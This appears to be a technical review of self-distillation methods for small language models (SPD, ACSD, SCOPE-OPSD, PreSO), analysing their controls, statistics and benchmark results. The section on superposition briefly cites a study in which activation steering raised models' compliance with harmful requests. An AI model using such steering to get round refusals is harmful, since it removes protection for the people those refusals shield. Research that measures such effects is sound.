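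The bottom, complement and shuffled controls may have used a different number of runs or questions from the main experiments, because their standard deviations don't fit three runs on 100 questions. For example, three such scores that average exactly 17.0 can have a standard deviation of 1.0 (sample formula) or 0.8 (population formula), but not 0.9.

As a control, Hao and colleagues shuffled the calibration labels before extracting the subspace, so that the answers no longer matched the problems. Scores fell to about the level of PSR, which is the best evidence in the paper that correct answers matter to the extraction. The loss still covered a number at the end of each solution, so shuffling should have done little harm if SPD only needed directions for producing a number in the right place.

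The size of this drop is surprising. The decomposition ignores the sign of a gradient, so a direction that makes the right number more likely should also rank high if it makes a wrong number less likely. I would therefore expect the two subspaces to have many directions in common. A researcher could measure their overlap as

$$\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{tr}(P_1 P_2)$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two projections and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 0.5 for random ones that keep half of all directions. If the overlap turned out to be close to 1, the difference in scores would be hard to attribute to the subspace.

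Hao and colleagues don't report a test with a purely random subspace. The bottom and shuffled directions both come from gradients, so we can't tell from either what an arbitrary projection does. A random control would be especially informative on SVAMP, where even the half of the directions expected to be useless beat PSR. Disturbing attention at two layers may produce more useful training text whichever directions are used, much as SSD benefits from an unusual temperature.

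### The student outperforms its teacher

SPD's training loss is lowest when the student reproduces the hooked model's probabilities exactly. A perfect student would therefore get the hooked model's test scores. The actual student does much better:

| Benchmark | Untrained model | Hooked model | SPD student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11.0 | 18.3 | 23.0 |
| SVAMP | 16.0 | 14.7 | 32.3 |
| MBPP | 17.0 | 16.3 | 27.0 |

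Hao and colleagues describe the training as distilling an internally selected version of the model back into the original. That could explain some of the gain on GSM8K. But the model with the projection applied was no better than the original at SVAMP or MBPP, so the trained model's gains there can't come from copying its accuracy.

One possible explanation is that some properties of the text are easier to learn than others. Thousands of projected solutions may share a layout, list the quantities in order and end with a stated answer, while their mistakes vary from problem to problem. Gentle fine-tuning would mostly teach the student what the solutions have in common. The student could then work in this tidier way and still read the question correctly, because its own attention is undamaged. The projection would improve the student by changing the form of the solutions, even though it makes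 some of the arithmetic worse.

Training may also have removed unlikely tokens from the student's predictions at positions that have only one good continuation, as it does in SSD. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by comparing the token probabilities of the student, the hooked model and the untrained model on the same solutions. If the student's probabilities moved towards the hooked model's at the start and end of a solution, but not in the calculations, that would support the first explanation.

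### How much 100 questions can show

At a score of 23 per cent, a test of 100 questions has a standard error of about four percentage points. The deviations that Hao and colleagues report are smaller because they measure how much the score changes between runs of the procedure with different random seeds. All three students answer the same 100 questions, so if those questions happen to suit SPD, running more seeds won't reveal it. Likewise, the "± 0.0" for the untrained model means only that its score didn't change between runs.

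On the 200 pooled GSM8K and SVAMP questions, SPD leads PSR by 9.5 points, or 2.3 standard errors, and the shuffled control by 10.2 points, or 2.4 standard errors. Its lead over the bottom directions is 6.7 points, or only 1.6 standard errors. These figures treat the scores as independent, which probably overstates the uncertainty because the models answer the same questions. For example, a rise from 11 to 23 correct answers has a standard error of 3.8 points if the student gained 14 questions and lost two, but 5.5 points if it gained 22 and lost ten. The paper gives only totals, so readers can't tell which case is closer. Using all 1,319 GSM8K test questions would reduce the standard error of a 23 per cent score to 1.2 points.

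Hao and colleagues also tried two energy rules for choosing the rank. The 90 per cent rule gave 20.3 per cent on GSM8K and 33.3 per cent on SVAMP. The 95 per cent rule gave 16.7 per cent on GSM8K, no better than PSR, and 29.3 per cent on SVAMP.

Together with the tests of calibration size, that makes nine settings. Their average on GSM8K is 20.4 per cent, 3.4 points above PSR. The default setting leads PSR by 6.0 points, so much of its gain on GSM8K may depend on a lucky choice of setting. On SVAMP, the average is 30.2 per cent, and all nine settings beat both PSR and the bottom directions, so the gain there doesn't depend on a lucky choice.

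### Labelled answers and rival methods

SPD uses a few dozen solved problems that PSR doesn't have. To test whether these alone explain the difference, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5B model directly on them. With 50 examples, the model's score rose from 11.0 to 11.3 per cent on GSM8K and from 16.0 to 19.0 per cent on SVAMP. On MBPP, it rose from 17.0 to 20.3 per cent, while SPD reached 27.0 per cent with only 20 labelled examples.

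The direct fine-tuning test makes it unlikely that SPD's students improve because some of the gold answers leak into their training. But direct fine-tuning had little chance to work in this test. If it also ran for five epochs, the model trained on 250 examples in total, while an SPD student in mathematics trained on 37,365. A low learning rate that suits the larger set may barely change the model in so few steps. A stronger control would put some of the solved problems in the prompt while the unaltered model writes its training text. This would use the same labels and the same amount of training, but no projection.

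Hao and colleagues also adapted two other self-distillation methods to the 0.5B model and the same small set of labels. OPSD (on-policy self-distillation) shows the reference solution to a copy of the model, and the student learns from that copy's token probabilities. SD-Zero has the model revise its own answers and uses their correctness to produce a training signal for each token.

| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | MBPP | MMLU | BBH |
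|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 11.0 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 46.0 | 32.7 |
| OPSD | 20.0 | 34.7 | 2.7 | 43.0 | 30.7 |
| SD-Zero | 13.3 | 21.3 | 13.7 | 47.3 | 25.3 |
| SPD | 23.0 | 32.3 | 27.0 | 49.7 | 38.1 |

SPD scores highest on four of the five tests. OPSD scores slightly higher on the fifth, SVAMP, which is the source of two of the three headline gains. On mathematics as a whole, the two methods' scores are too close to tell which is better with tests of this size.

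OPSD's near-total failure on MBPP looks more like broken output than a loss of programming skill, though the paper doesn't examine the failed programs. The comparison also limits the other methods to the 20 to 50 labelled examples that SPD uses, so it shows that SPD works better with very few labels, but not which method is best for a developer who has thousands.

### Unusually low starting scores

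The untrained models score far lower on GSM8K in these experiments than elsewhere. The table compares their scores with those in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), by the Alibaba team that built the Qwen models, and in *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026), a study of more efficient training methods.

| Model | Untrained, SPD experiments | After SPD | Qwen team's evaluation | Training-methods study |
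|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.0 | 23.0 | 49.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.0 | 50.0 | 91.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 57.0 | 58.0 | 94.8 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.0 | 40.0 | 84.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.0 | 33.0 | – | 85.1 |

After SPD, the smallest model still scores less than half of what the Qwen team measured before any such training. The same is true of Llama, and Qwen3-4B scores less than half of what *Rethinking Local Learning* reports for it. On MBPP, the 0.5B student scores 27.0 per cent, well below the 49.6 per cent reported in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*.

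Different prompts and scoring rules can change a benchmark result considerably. The two outside evaluations differ by 8 points on the 7B model and 15 on Llama. But they are much closer to each other than to the scores of Hao and colleagues, which are at least 30 points lower than either for every model that both cover.

The gap is much smaller on multiple-choice questions, where the model answers with a letter, than on tests where it has to write a solution. With five worked examples in the prompt, the Qwen team measured 47.5 per cent on MMLU for the 0.5B model before instruction tuning, close to the 46.0 per cent that Hao and colleagues report for the tuned version. For the 7B and 14B models, the gaps are 9 and 7 points. This difference between the tests suggests that the low scores have more to do with how the models write and end their answers than with what they know.

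The published samples support this, since the unaltered model tends to carry on with new questions after answering, which can lose it credit for a correct solution. Developers train instruction-tuned models on conversations in which special markers show where an answer ends, and Hao and colleagues may have given the model plain text without those markers.

If so, part of SPD's gain may come from teaching the model to state its answer and stop, as the projected solutions in the samples do. The 0.5B model's GSM8K score is nearly 39 points below the Qwen team's, so the model could gain 12 points just by doing this in about a third of the cases where it would otherwise lose credit.

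But this explanation fits the larger models poorly. They lose even more points to the evaluation, so they should benefit most from learning to finish, yet they gained only one to three points on GSM8K. A length limit could explain the small gains if larger models write longer solutions and run out of tokens before the answer, since training on cut-off text would not help. Differences in how the projection changes each model's text could also explain them.

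The control experiments also suggest that the directions matter. Top directions from correct labels did better than those from shuffled labels, even though both losses were computed on a final number. The results depended on which tokens the calibration loss covered, too. On MBPP, programs have to pass tests, so the gain requires working code, although a program can still fail because the surrounding text confuses the scoring.

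The evidence supports a modest effect of the chosen directions on the smallest model's training text, but it doesn't establish that the student became better at arithmetic. One simple way to check would be to run the untrained model and the student on the full GSM8K test, with the proper conversation format and a generous length limit. If the untrained 0.5B model scored about 50 per cent and the student did no better, the original gain would have come mostly from presentation rather than better arithmetic. Nobody appears to have published such a test or an independent replication.

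### Can a subspace isolate one skill?

Even if the student's arithmetic did improve, the subspace need not contain arithmetic and nothing else. One reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, model an activation as

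$$x = \sum_{k=1}^{n} f_k v_k + \varepsilon, \qquad n > d$$

where $f_k$ is the amount of feature $k$, $v_k$ is its direction, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular.

Suppose a two-dimensional activation has to represent arithmetic, politeness and page layout, with directions 120 degrees apart. Projecting onto the arithmetic direction leaves the number

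$$f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_2 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_3$$

so the other two features still affect the result. An activation with 1.5 units of arithmetic and one of politeness projects to the same point as an activation with one unit of arithmetic alone. SPD keeps half of all directions, so most unrelated features would survive in part. Such a projection can change the balance between features, but it can't isolate one of them.

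Pham and colleagues also show that a difference of class means can miss information. Two classes may have the same average along a direction but different spreads. To use this, they multiply the activation by a random matrix $A$ that maps it into a larger space, apply a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, add a steering vector $d_s$ there, and map the result back:

$$x \to A^{+}\sigma^{-1}\big(\sigma(Ax) + \alpha d_s\big)$$

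Here $A^{+}$ reverses the multiplication by $A$. In a test of whether steering could make models comply with harmful requests, this method raised the success rate over an existing steering method by 6 per cent for Gemma-2-9B and about 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B. The models' general ability stayed about the same.

These gains fit the idea that one linear direction doesn't capture everything about a behaviour, but they don't prove it. The theoretical guarantee only applies when the classes differ enough in spread relative to the difference in their means. The experiment also can't serve as the random control that SPD lacks, because the steering vector still comes from labelled examples even though the larger space is random.

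A change in behaviour after an edit can also mislead researchers about what a subspace contains. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed this in 2023 for activation patching, in which researchers replace part of an activation with the same part from another prompt. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first tracks a feature but has no effect on later layers, while the second affects the output but is normally zero. If the activation is (1, 0), and a prompt with the feature reversed gives (−1, 0), replacing only the part along the diagonal produces (0, −1). The output changes, so the diagonal appears to carry the feature, although the model never used the diagonal that way.

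Projection can have a similar effect. Projecting (1, 0) onto the diagonal gives (0.5, 0.5), which activates the second number without any patching. In this small example, SPD's gradients would favour the second number over the diagonal, because the first number has no effect on the loss. But a gradient measures how much a direction could affect the answer, not how much the model normally uses it.

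The evidence for a field-specific subspace would be stronger if mathematics examples helped with mathematics more than other examples did. On SVAMP, the model scored 32.3 per cent with mathematics examples and 19.3 per cent with multiple-choice examples. On GSM8K, it did better with multiple-choice examples, scoring 26.7 per cent compared with 23.0 per cent with mathematics examples.

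## Using a steered copy of the model as the teacher

SPD's student trains on text that the hooked model wrote, including mistakes such as the wrong answer to the runner problem. Several methods from 2026 avoid this by having the student write its own solutions. An altered copy of the model reads them and computes the probability of every possible next token at each position. The student learns from these probabilities.

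### On-policy distillation

This kind of training is called on-policy distillation, because the text comes from the student's current policy, its present way of choosing tokens. Let $y$ be the student's answer to problem $x$. At position $t$, student and teacher both read the problem and the student's earlier tokens. The student then gives each possible next token $v$ a probability $p_t(v)$, and the teacher gives it $q_t(v)$. A common loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, averaged over the answer:

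$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} q_t(v)\,\big[\ln q_t(v) - \ln p_t(v)\big]$$

The loss is zero if the two models agree everywhere. After each update, the student writes new answers and the teacher scores those.

Suppose the student has finished a calculation and gives "So" and "Wait" a probability of 50 per cent each, while the teacher gives them 90 and 10 per cent. The divergence at this position is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. Training raises the student's score for "So" and lowers its score for "Wait", whichever word the student wrote.

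This version is the forward KL divergence, which weights each token by the teacher's probability. *Latent On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that uses the reverse KL divergence, which weights each token by the student's probability, so that the student concentrates on behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability.

SPD is more similar to this than it looks. If the hooked model samples from its full probabilities, SPD's loss has the same average gradient as the forward divergence computed on text generated by the hooked model. The main difference is therefore which model generates the text. Training on the full probabilities also gives a less noisy signal than training on one sampled token.

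OPSD makes the teacher differ from the student by showing it a reference solution. A steering vector can do this without one.

### Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation

In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (ACSD), Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) build a steering vector from the model's own attempts at mathematics problems. The model tries 512 problems four times each, for a total of 2,048 attempts. The positive group contains the attempts that reach the correct answer within a token budget, which is 8,192 tokens for the main model and 4,096 for the other four. The contrast group contains all other attempts, including correct ones that ran over the budget.

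The method scales every token's activation $h$ to length one, averages each group and takes the difference:

$$\mu_{\pm} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}_{\pm}|}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}_{\pm}} \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_-\rVert}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_+$ and $\mathcal{H}_-$ are the activations from the two groups, up to the budget. The scaling stops a few very long activations from dominating, though attempts with more tokens still count for more. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model with the edit

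$$h \to h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, d$$

at one layer. The added vector grows with the activation, so $\alpha = 0.3$ always means a shift of 30 per cent of its length. For the arrow (3, 4) and a horizontal direction, that gives (4.5, 4).

To choose the layer and strength, Lu and colleagues took one attempt from the contrast group for each of 256 other problems and cut it off after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of its length. The model then continued each attempt twice. With DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, 26.6 per cent of continuations ended correctly without steering. The best of 78 combinations of layer and strength, layer 18 with $\alpha = 0.3$, raised this to 66.0 per cent. Picking the best of 78 inflates the result a little, but with 512 continuations per setting it can't explain a gain of 39 points. Some of the gain may come from more continuations finishing within the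 limit of 12,288 tokens, because the vector favours short attempts.

The student then trains for 200 updates on the first 4,096 tokens of its answers. Its loss caps the contribution of each token in the vocabulary:

$$\sum_v \min\!\Big(q_t(v)\,\big[\ln q_t(v) - \ln p_t(v)\big],\; 0.06\Big)$$

The cap keeps single words from dominating, but it can also turn the update against the teacher's preference. A capped term is constant, so its slope is zero and only the other terms affect the update. In the example above, the term for "So" is 0.53. Capping it leaves only the term for "Wait", and the update slightly favours "Wait" although the teacher prefers "So". This follows from the formula, but Lu and colleagues don't report how often it happens. It can't happen where the models nearly agree.

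### Results in mathematics and programming

The table shows average percentage scores over 12 attempts per problem on four sets of 30 competition problems: AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT). GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that samples several answers and rewards the correct ones. RLCSD combines GRPO with a comparison between teachers that have seen correct solutions and teachers that have seen incorrect ones.

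| Model | Untrained | GRPO | OPSD | RLCSD | ACSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.4 | 43.1 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 64.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 63.5 | 65.3 |

ACSD has the highest average for every model, but its lead over the next best method is only 0.1 to 1.6 points. One problem that changes from never solved to always solved adds 0.8 points to an average. In the 20 individual comparisons, ACSD leads in 13, ties with OPSD in two and trails in five. GRPO beats it on HMMT with the first model (55.8 against 55.3) and on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B (76.1 against 75.6). OPSD beats it on AIME 2026 with the 7B model and on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-4B, and RLCSD beats it on AIME 2026 with OLMo.

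The reported gains over the untrained models are probably somewhat too high. Lu and colleagues follow the original OPSD paper in choosing the best checkpoint (saved version of the student) separately for each benchmark, so the four scores may come from different checkpoints.

For programming, they extracted a new vector from attempts at Codeforces problems and tested the first model on the 175 problems of LiveCodeBench v6. The share solved at the first attempt rose from 49.6 to 51.0 per cent, and the share solved at least once in 12 attempts rose from 65.7 to 70.9 per cent. RLCSD came closest to ACSD on both measures, with 49.7 and 68.6 per cent. Excluding the search for a layer and strength, ACSD's preparation and training took 79 GPU-hours, compared with 62 for training OPSD, 101 for GRPO and 642 for RLCSD.

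### What the ACSD vector contains

Lu and colleagues tried replacing the vector with a random one, a shuffled version of the original, and its reverse, all at the same layer and strength. The student's accuracy fell during training with each replacement but rose with the original vector, so steering the teacher in an arbitrary direction is not enough to improve the student.

Two other vectors help show what the direction represents. The first was built by comparing 914 correct attempts within the budget with 913 correct attempts beyond it, and it also improved the student. The second was built by comparing 221 wrong attempts with 221 correct ones of similar length. It helped at first, but accuracy then fell below that of the untrained model. The small sample probably does not explain this failure, because the full method still reached 70.8 per cent with a vector built from only 64 attempts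 at 16 problems. Much of the useful signal therefore seems to be about reaching an answer efficiently.

Steering can make a model much worse at writing solutions. When Lu and colleagues left the steering on while the first model solved the benchmark problems from the beginning, its score fell from 67.6 to 25.6 per cent. The 7B model fell from 40.4 to 13.8 per cent, while the other three, which use weaker steering, changed by less than two points. SPD would train on these steered solutions, and most of the first model's would be wrong. Yet when the same steered model was used only to score the student's text, the student reached 71.9 per cent.

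It is less clear why the teacher works so well. Lu and colleagues point out that its corrections stay strong late in an answer, while an OPSD teacher's corrections fall from 97 per cent as large as ACSD's in the first 2,000 tokens to 66 per cent as large beyond 16,000. But in the main experiments both methods train only on the first 4,096 tokens, so the late difference can't directly explain those results.

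### Correcting a teacher that has seen the answer

Steering can also correct a teacher that does have a reference solution. Such a teacher tends to write phrases like "the example solution uses", and the student learns to write them too, even though it has no solution to refer to. *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary OPSD raised the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with such references from 13.6 to 66.7 per cent and lowered its accuracy from 59.4 to 52.5 per cent.

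Their method, ST-OPSD, changes the teacher's activations by subtracting a vector for citing the reference and adding one for reconsidering a step ("wait", "let me check"). The table shows average accuracy in per cent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT.

| Model | Untrained | OPSD | OPSD with random vector | ST-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 66.1 |
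| OLMo-7B | 63.9 | 60.6 | 57.5 | 63.3 |

References to unseen solutions fell back to 13.1 per cent with Qwen3-4B. The random vector had the same length as the real one, so the direction matters. Prompting the teacher to double-check its steps and not mention the solution did worse than ordinary OPSD. Steering the teacher mostly repairs damage that OPSD caused. On AIME 2025, the two Qwen models still scored 1.6 and 4.2 points lower than before training.

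In Lu and colleagues' experiments, OPSD instead raised Qwen3-4B's average by 2.9 points. Chen, Liu and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high, allowed answers up to twice as long and used a different divergence. The benefit of steering a teacher therefore depends a good deal on how well the unsteered version was tuned.

### SCOPE-OPSD: a subspace for the gap between teacher and student

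Two further methods leave the generating model alone and apply a projection to the training target. The first, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-OPSD*, keeps OPSD's usual loss and adds a second one. At each position, let $e_t$ be the student's activation after the last layer minus that of the teacher, which has seen the solution. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hid}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \frac{\lVert F^\top e_t\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(F^\top F)}$$

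where $F$ is a fixed matrix with 64 columns. It pulls the student towards the teacher along 64 directions and ignores the rest of the gap.

Two measurements on 128 calibration prompts determine $F$. One is the covariance of $e_t$, which shows where the gap is usually large. The other is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly a small move in each direction changes the next-token probabilities. If a direction has sensitivity $\lambda$ and $\mu$ is a typical sensitivity, its weight is

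$$a(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{\mu}\,e^{\,1-\lambda/\mu}$$

The weight is 1 at $\lambda = \mu$, 0.25 at $\lambda = \mu/10$ and 0.09 at $\lambda = 5\mu$. Directions with little effect on the output therefore get low weights, as do those with the greatest effect, which the usual loss already covers. The columns of $F$ come from the 64 leading directions of the weighted covariance. Because of the weights, $F$ also rescales the gap, so it is not strictly an orthogonal projection.

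The control is unusually careful. It uses 64 random directions with the same stretching factors, and its coefficient is set so that the extra loss has the same average gradient size at the start of training. The scores are average percentages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT after 75 updates.

| Model | Untrained | OPSD | With random directions | With chosen directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.41 | 41.48 | 41.94 | 43.33 |
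| Qwen3-4B | 60.65 | 62.13 | 63.43 | 63.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.69 | 64.45 | 64.35 | 65.28 |

The chosen directions beat random ones fairly consistently, but by a small margin. Each score covers 1,080 answers, so the differences for the three models are 15, 4 and 10 correct answers. With the 4B model, random directions gain 1.30 points over OPSD, and the chosen directions gain 1.67. Across four checkpoints for each model, the chosen directions scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons.

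Tests with the smallest model suggest that selecting directions helps. Matching all 2,048 numbers of the activation gave 41.82 per cent, slightly less than matching 64 random directions. Choosing directions only by the size of the gap gave 42.41 per cent. Using 32 directions gave 42.61 per cent, and using 128 gave 42.27. The exact subspace seems to matter less. Subspaces from two halves of the calibration prompts were only partly aligned (0.369, where 1 means identical). Yet each captured more than four times as much of the gap on the other half as random directions did.

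### PreSO: projecting the effect of a hint

*PreSO* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) projects the change a hint makes to the model's activations. The hint gives a key step of the solution but not the answer. The model processes the same partial answer twice, once with the hint and once with an empty hint field, and the shift $\Delta$ is the difference between the two last-layer activations.

The method works in three stages:

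1. Before training, it sorts the problems into four clusters by the model's activation at the end of each question.
2. During a warm-up period, the student learns to match the full activation with the hint. The method collects the shifts in each cluster, finds their 128 leading directions by singular value decomposition and builds a projection $P_c$ for cluster $c$.
3. For the rest of training, the student's activation $h$ has to match the target $h + P_c\Delta$, scaled to length one.

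A two-dimensional example that leaves out the scaling shows how this differs from SPD. Suppose the student's activation is (3, 4) and the hint changes it to (5, 1), a shift of (2, −3). Projecting the shift onto the horizontal axis gives (2, 0), so the target is (5, 4). Projecting the whole activation, as SPD does with keys and values, would also remove the student's original vertical component of 4.

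The next table gives average percentage scores on five competition benchmarks, with the Qwen models' long "thinking" mode switched off. The middle columns use the best checkpoint for each benchmark.

| Model | Untrained | Best rival | PreSO | PreSO, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.6 | 25.4 | 29.4 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.0 | 39.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9 | 40.5 | 46.9 | 46.9 |

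PreSO's gains are larger than those of ACSD or SCOPE-OPSD, and they last. OPSD, given the same hints, ended at 26.2 per cent with the 8B model, well below the untrained score. But PreSO also makes answers longer, and some of its gain may come from restoring the extended reasoning that thinking mode provides. When Yang and colleagues tested the 1.7B student with thinking mode on, PreSO averaged 60.0 per cent on three benchmarks, against 58.9 for the best rival and 54.2 for the untrained model. PreSO also led when all methods had the same token limit, at limits from 2,000 to 16,000, so longer answers don't fully explain its gains.

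Steering with the full shift, without the projection, produces much of the gain. With the 8B model, the full shift raised the AIME 2024 score from 25.6 to 33.6 per cent, and projecting it raised the score to 37.0. On AIME 2025, the score rose from 18.6 to 22.8 per cent with the full shift and to 26.7 with the projection. In tests with the smallest model, projecting onto random directions or the lowest-ranked ones did worse than projecting onto the highest-ranked ones, even after Yang and colleagues rescaled the projected shifts to the same length.

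They also tested what the leading directions represent. Correct hints for related problems gave subspaces with an average overlap of 0.58, compared with about 0.30 for wrong hints or hints from other problems, and 0.03 for random subspaces. Training with the wrong hints gave smaller gains that soon faded. But just naming a problem's topic produced shifts about as consistent as those from hints, and students learned less from the topic shifts. So directions that recur across problems aren't always useful, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that their subspace separates transferable knowledge from the rest.

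### How the designs compare with SPD

| | SPD | ACSD | SCOPE-OPSD | PreSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the training text | hooked model | student | student | student |
| Edit | projects keys and values at two layers | adds a vector to the teacher's activations | projects the gap between student and teacher | projects the shift caused by a hint |
| Labels | 20 to 50 solved examples | final answers to 768 problems, to build and tune the teacher | a solution for each of 29,434 training problems | a hint for each training problem |
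| Controls for direction | lowest-ranked directions, complement, shuffled labels | random, shuffled and reversed vectors | random directions with matched stretching and gradient size | random and lowest-ranked directions, also at matched length |

SPD needs the fewest labels. PreSO's hints came from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model than the 1.7B student. Hints written by the student itself worked slightly better (30.3 against 29.4 per cent) but made training take a third longer.

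Only SPD trains the student to reproduce whole solutions that may be wrong. In the other three methods, the student's text can be just as wrong, but the loss doesn't reward repeating it. The student can still learn the teacher's faults, such as referring to unseen solutions. An ACSD teacher isn't given the answer either, so it may well assign high probability to the next step in a mistaken calculation. *VSPO* (2026) describes an intermediate design, in which a steered model writes the answers for reinforcement learning but the update uses no steering.

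SCOPE-OPSD provides the best evidence that the choice of directions matters, because its random control matches both the number of directions and the initial strength of training. PreSO and ACSD also show that random directions do worse. SPD's evidence is weaker because Hao and colleagues report no random control.

None of the four papers on teachers and targets compares its method with SPD. A direct test would use SPD's hooked model as an on-policy teacher, with the same subspace and problems. If the resulting student did better than SPD's, mistakes in the projected text probably limit SPD's performance. If it did worse, students probably benefit from training on complete projected solutions, with their tidier layout and clear endings.

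## Whether the selected behaviour transfers to other tasks

A student trained on projected GSM8K solutions might also improve on other word problems, or even on programming and general-knowledge questions. The extracted direction or subspace might itself work on new prompts or in another model. Hao and colleagues tested their students on other datasets and in other fields, but always took the calibration examples and training prompts from the same dataset. Studies of steering vectors give better evidence on whether a direction can be reused.

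### Other datasets in the same field

Hao and colleagues tested each student on a second benchmark in the same field: CodeAlpaca after training on MBPP, SVAMP after GSM8K, and BBH after MMLU. Across five models, they made 15 comparisons with the untrained model and reported improvements in 14 for SPD, 7 for PSR and 8 for SSD. The scores in their table give 8 for PSR and 7 for SSD, plus two ties for SSD, so they may have swapped the two counts. The one comparison in which SPD brought no improvement must be a Llama result, because the other four models improved in all 12 of theirs. It is probably BBH, where Llama also did worse in the first version. SPD also improved a sixth model, Qwen3.5-4B, on all three benchmarks.

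This count includes gains as small as one question out of 300, which took Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 49.0 to 49.3 per cent on BBH. But if each comparison were a coin toss, 14 or more improvements out of 15 would happen about once in 2,000 tries. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since the models answer the same questions, but the consistency is more convincing than most of the individual gains. SPD also beat PSR in 11 of the 12 comparisons for the first four models, so retraining on the model's own text doesn't explain the pattern.

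In mathematics, the gains were often larger on the benchmark that supplied no training prompts. The table gives SPD's percentage-point gains over the untrained model, taken from the later version of the paper.

| Model | GSM8K (training prompts) | SVAMP (testing only) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 12.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3.0 | 5.0 |
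| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A student that had only learned the wording of GSM8K would gain more on GSM8K than on SVAMP, which is the opposite of the observed result. However, SVAMP problems need less arithmetic, so a student that had only learned to state its answer and stop might also gain more on SVAMP.

The evidence for programming is weaker because the CodeAlpaca loss can improve while programming gets worse, as happened with the 7B model after PSR.

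### Other fields

For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Hao and colleagues tested every student on all six benchmarks. Each row of the table shows a student whose calibration examples and training prompts both came from the field named in that row. Scores are percentages except for CodeAlpaca, where lower is better.

| Student | GSM8K | SVAMP | MBPP | CodeAlpaca | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
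| Untrained model | 11.0 ± 0.0 | 16.0 ± 0.0 | 17.0 ± 1.2 | 0.683 ± 0.000 | 46.0 ± 0.6 | 32.7 ± 0.0 |
| Mathematics | 23.0 ± 2.6 | 32.3 ± 1.2 | 17.3 ± 1.2 | 0.678 ± 0.000 | 47.7 ± 0.6 | 31.7 ± 0.6 |
| Code | 13.3 ± 3.2 | 15.0 ± 2.0 | 27.0 ± 2.0 | 0.678 ± 0.001 | 49.3 ± 0.6 | 35.2 ± 0.6 |
| Multiple choice | 26.7 ± 3.2 | 19.3 ± 2.5 | 21.3 ± 0.6 | 0.675 ± 0.012 | 49.7 ± 0.6 | 38.1 ± 0.6 |

Twelve of these results come from testing the student in a field other than the one it was trained in. Hao and colleagues describe only two as comparable to the untrained model, but by their error bars at least five show no clear gain. Mathematics training left the MBPP score unchanged and lowered the BBH score by a point. Code training lowered the SVAMP score by a point. Its gain on GSM8K was smaller than the variation between runs, as was the gain on CodeAlpaca after multiple-choice training.

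If we also count the uncertainty from the small test sets, the only cross-field accuracy gain larger than two standard errors is the rise from 11.0 to 26.7 per cent on GSM8K after multiple-choice training.

The multiple-choice student's lead over the mathematics student on GSM8K is well within the margin of error, so the two kinds of training seem to have worked about equally well on this test. On SVAMP, the mathematics student led by 13 points, or about two standard errors.

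### Shared reasoning or tidier answers

Hao and colleagues take the GSM8K result as a sign that the subspace captures a reasoning signal that several fields share, not just the multiple-choice format. But SSD, which uses no subspace, shows part of this effect. The table compares each method's scores after training on prompts from the benchmark's own field with its scores after training on multiple-choice prompts.

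| Method and prompts | GSM8K | SVAMP | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 11.0 | 16.0 | 17.0 |
| SSD, own field | 12.3 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| SSD, multiple choice | 19.0 | 14.3 | 12.0 |
| SPD, own field | 23.0 | 32.3 | 27.0 |
| SPD, multiple choice | 26.7 | 19.3 | 21.3 |

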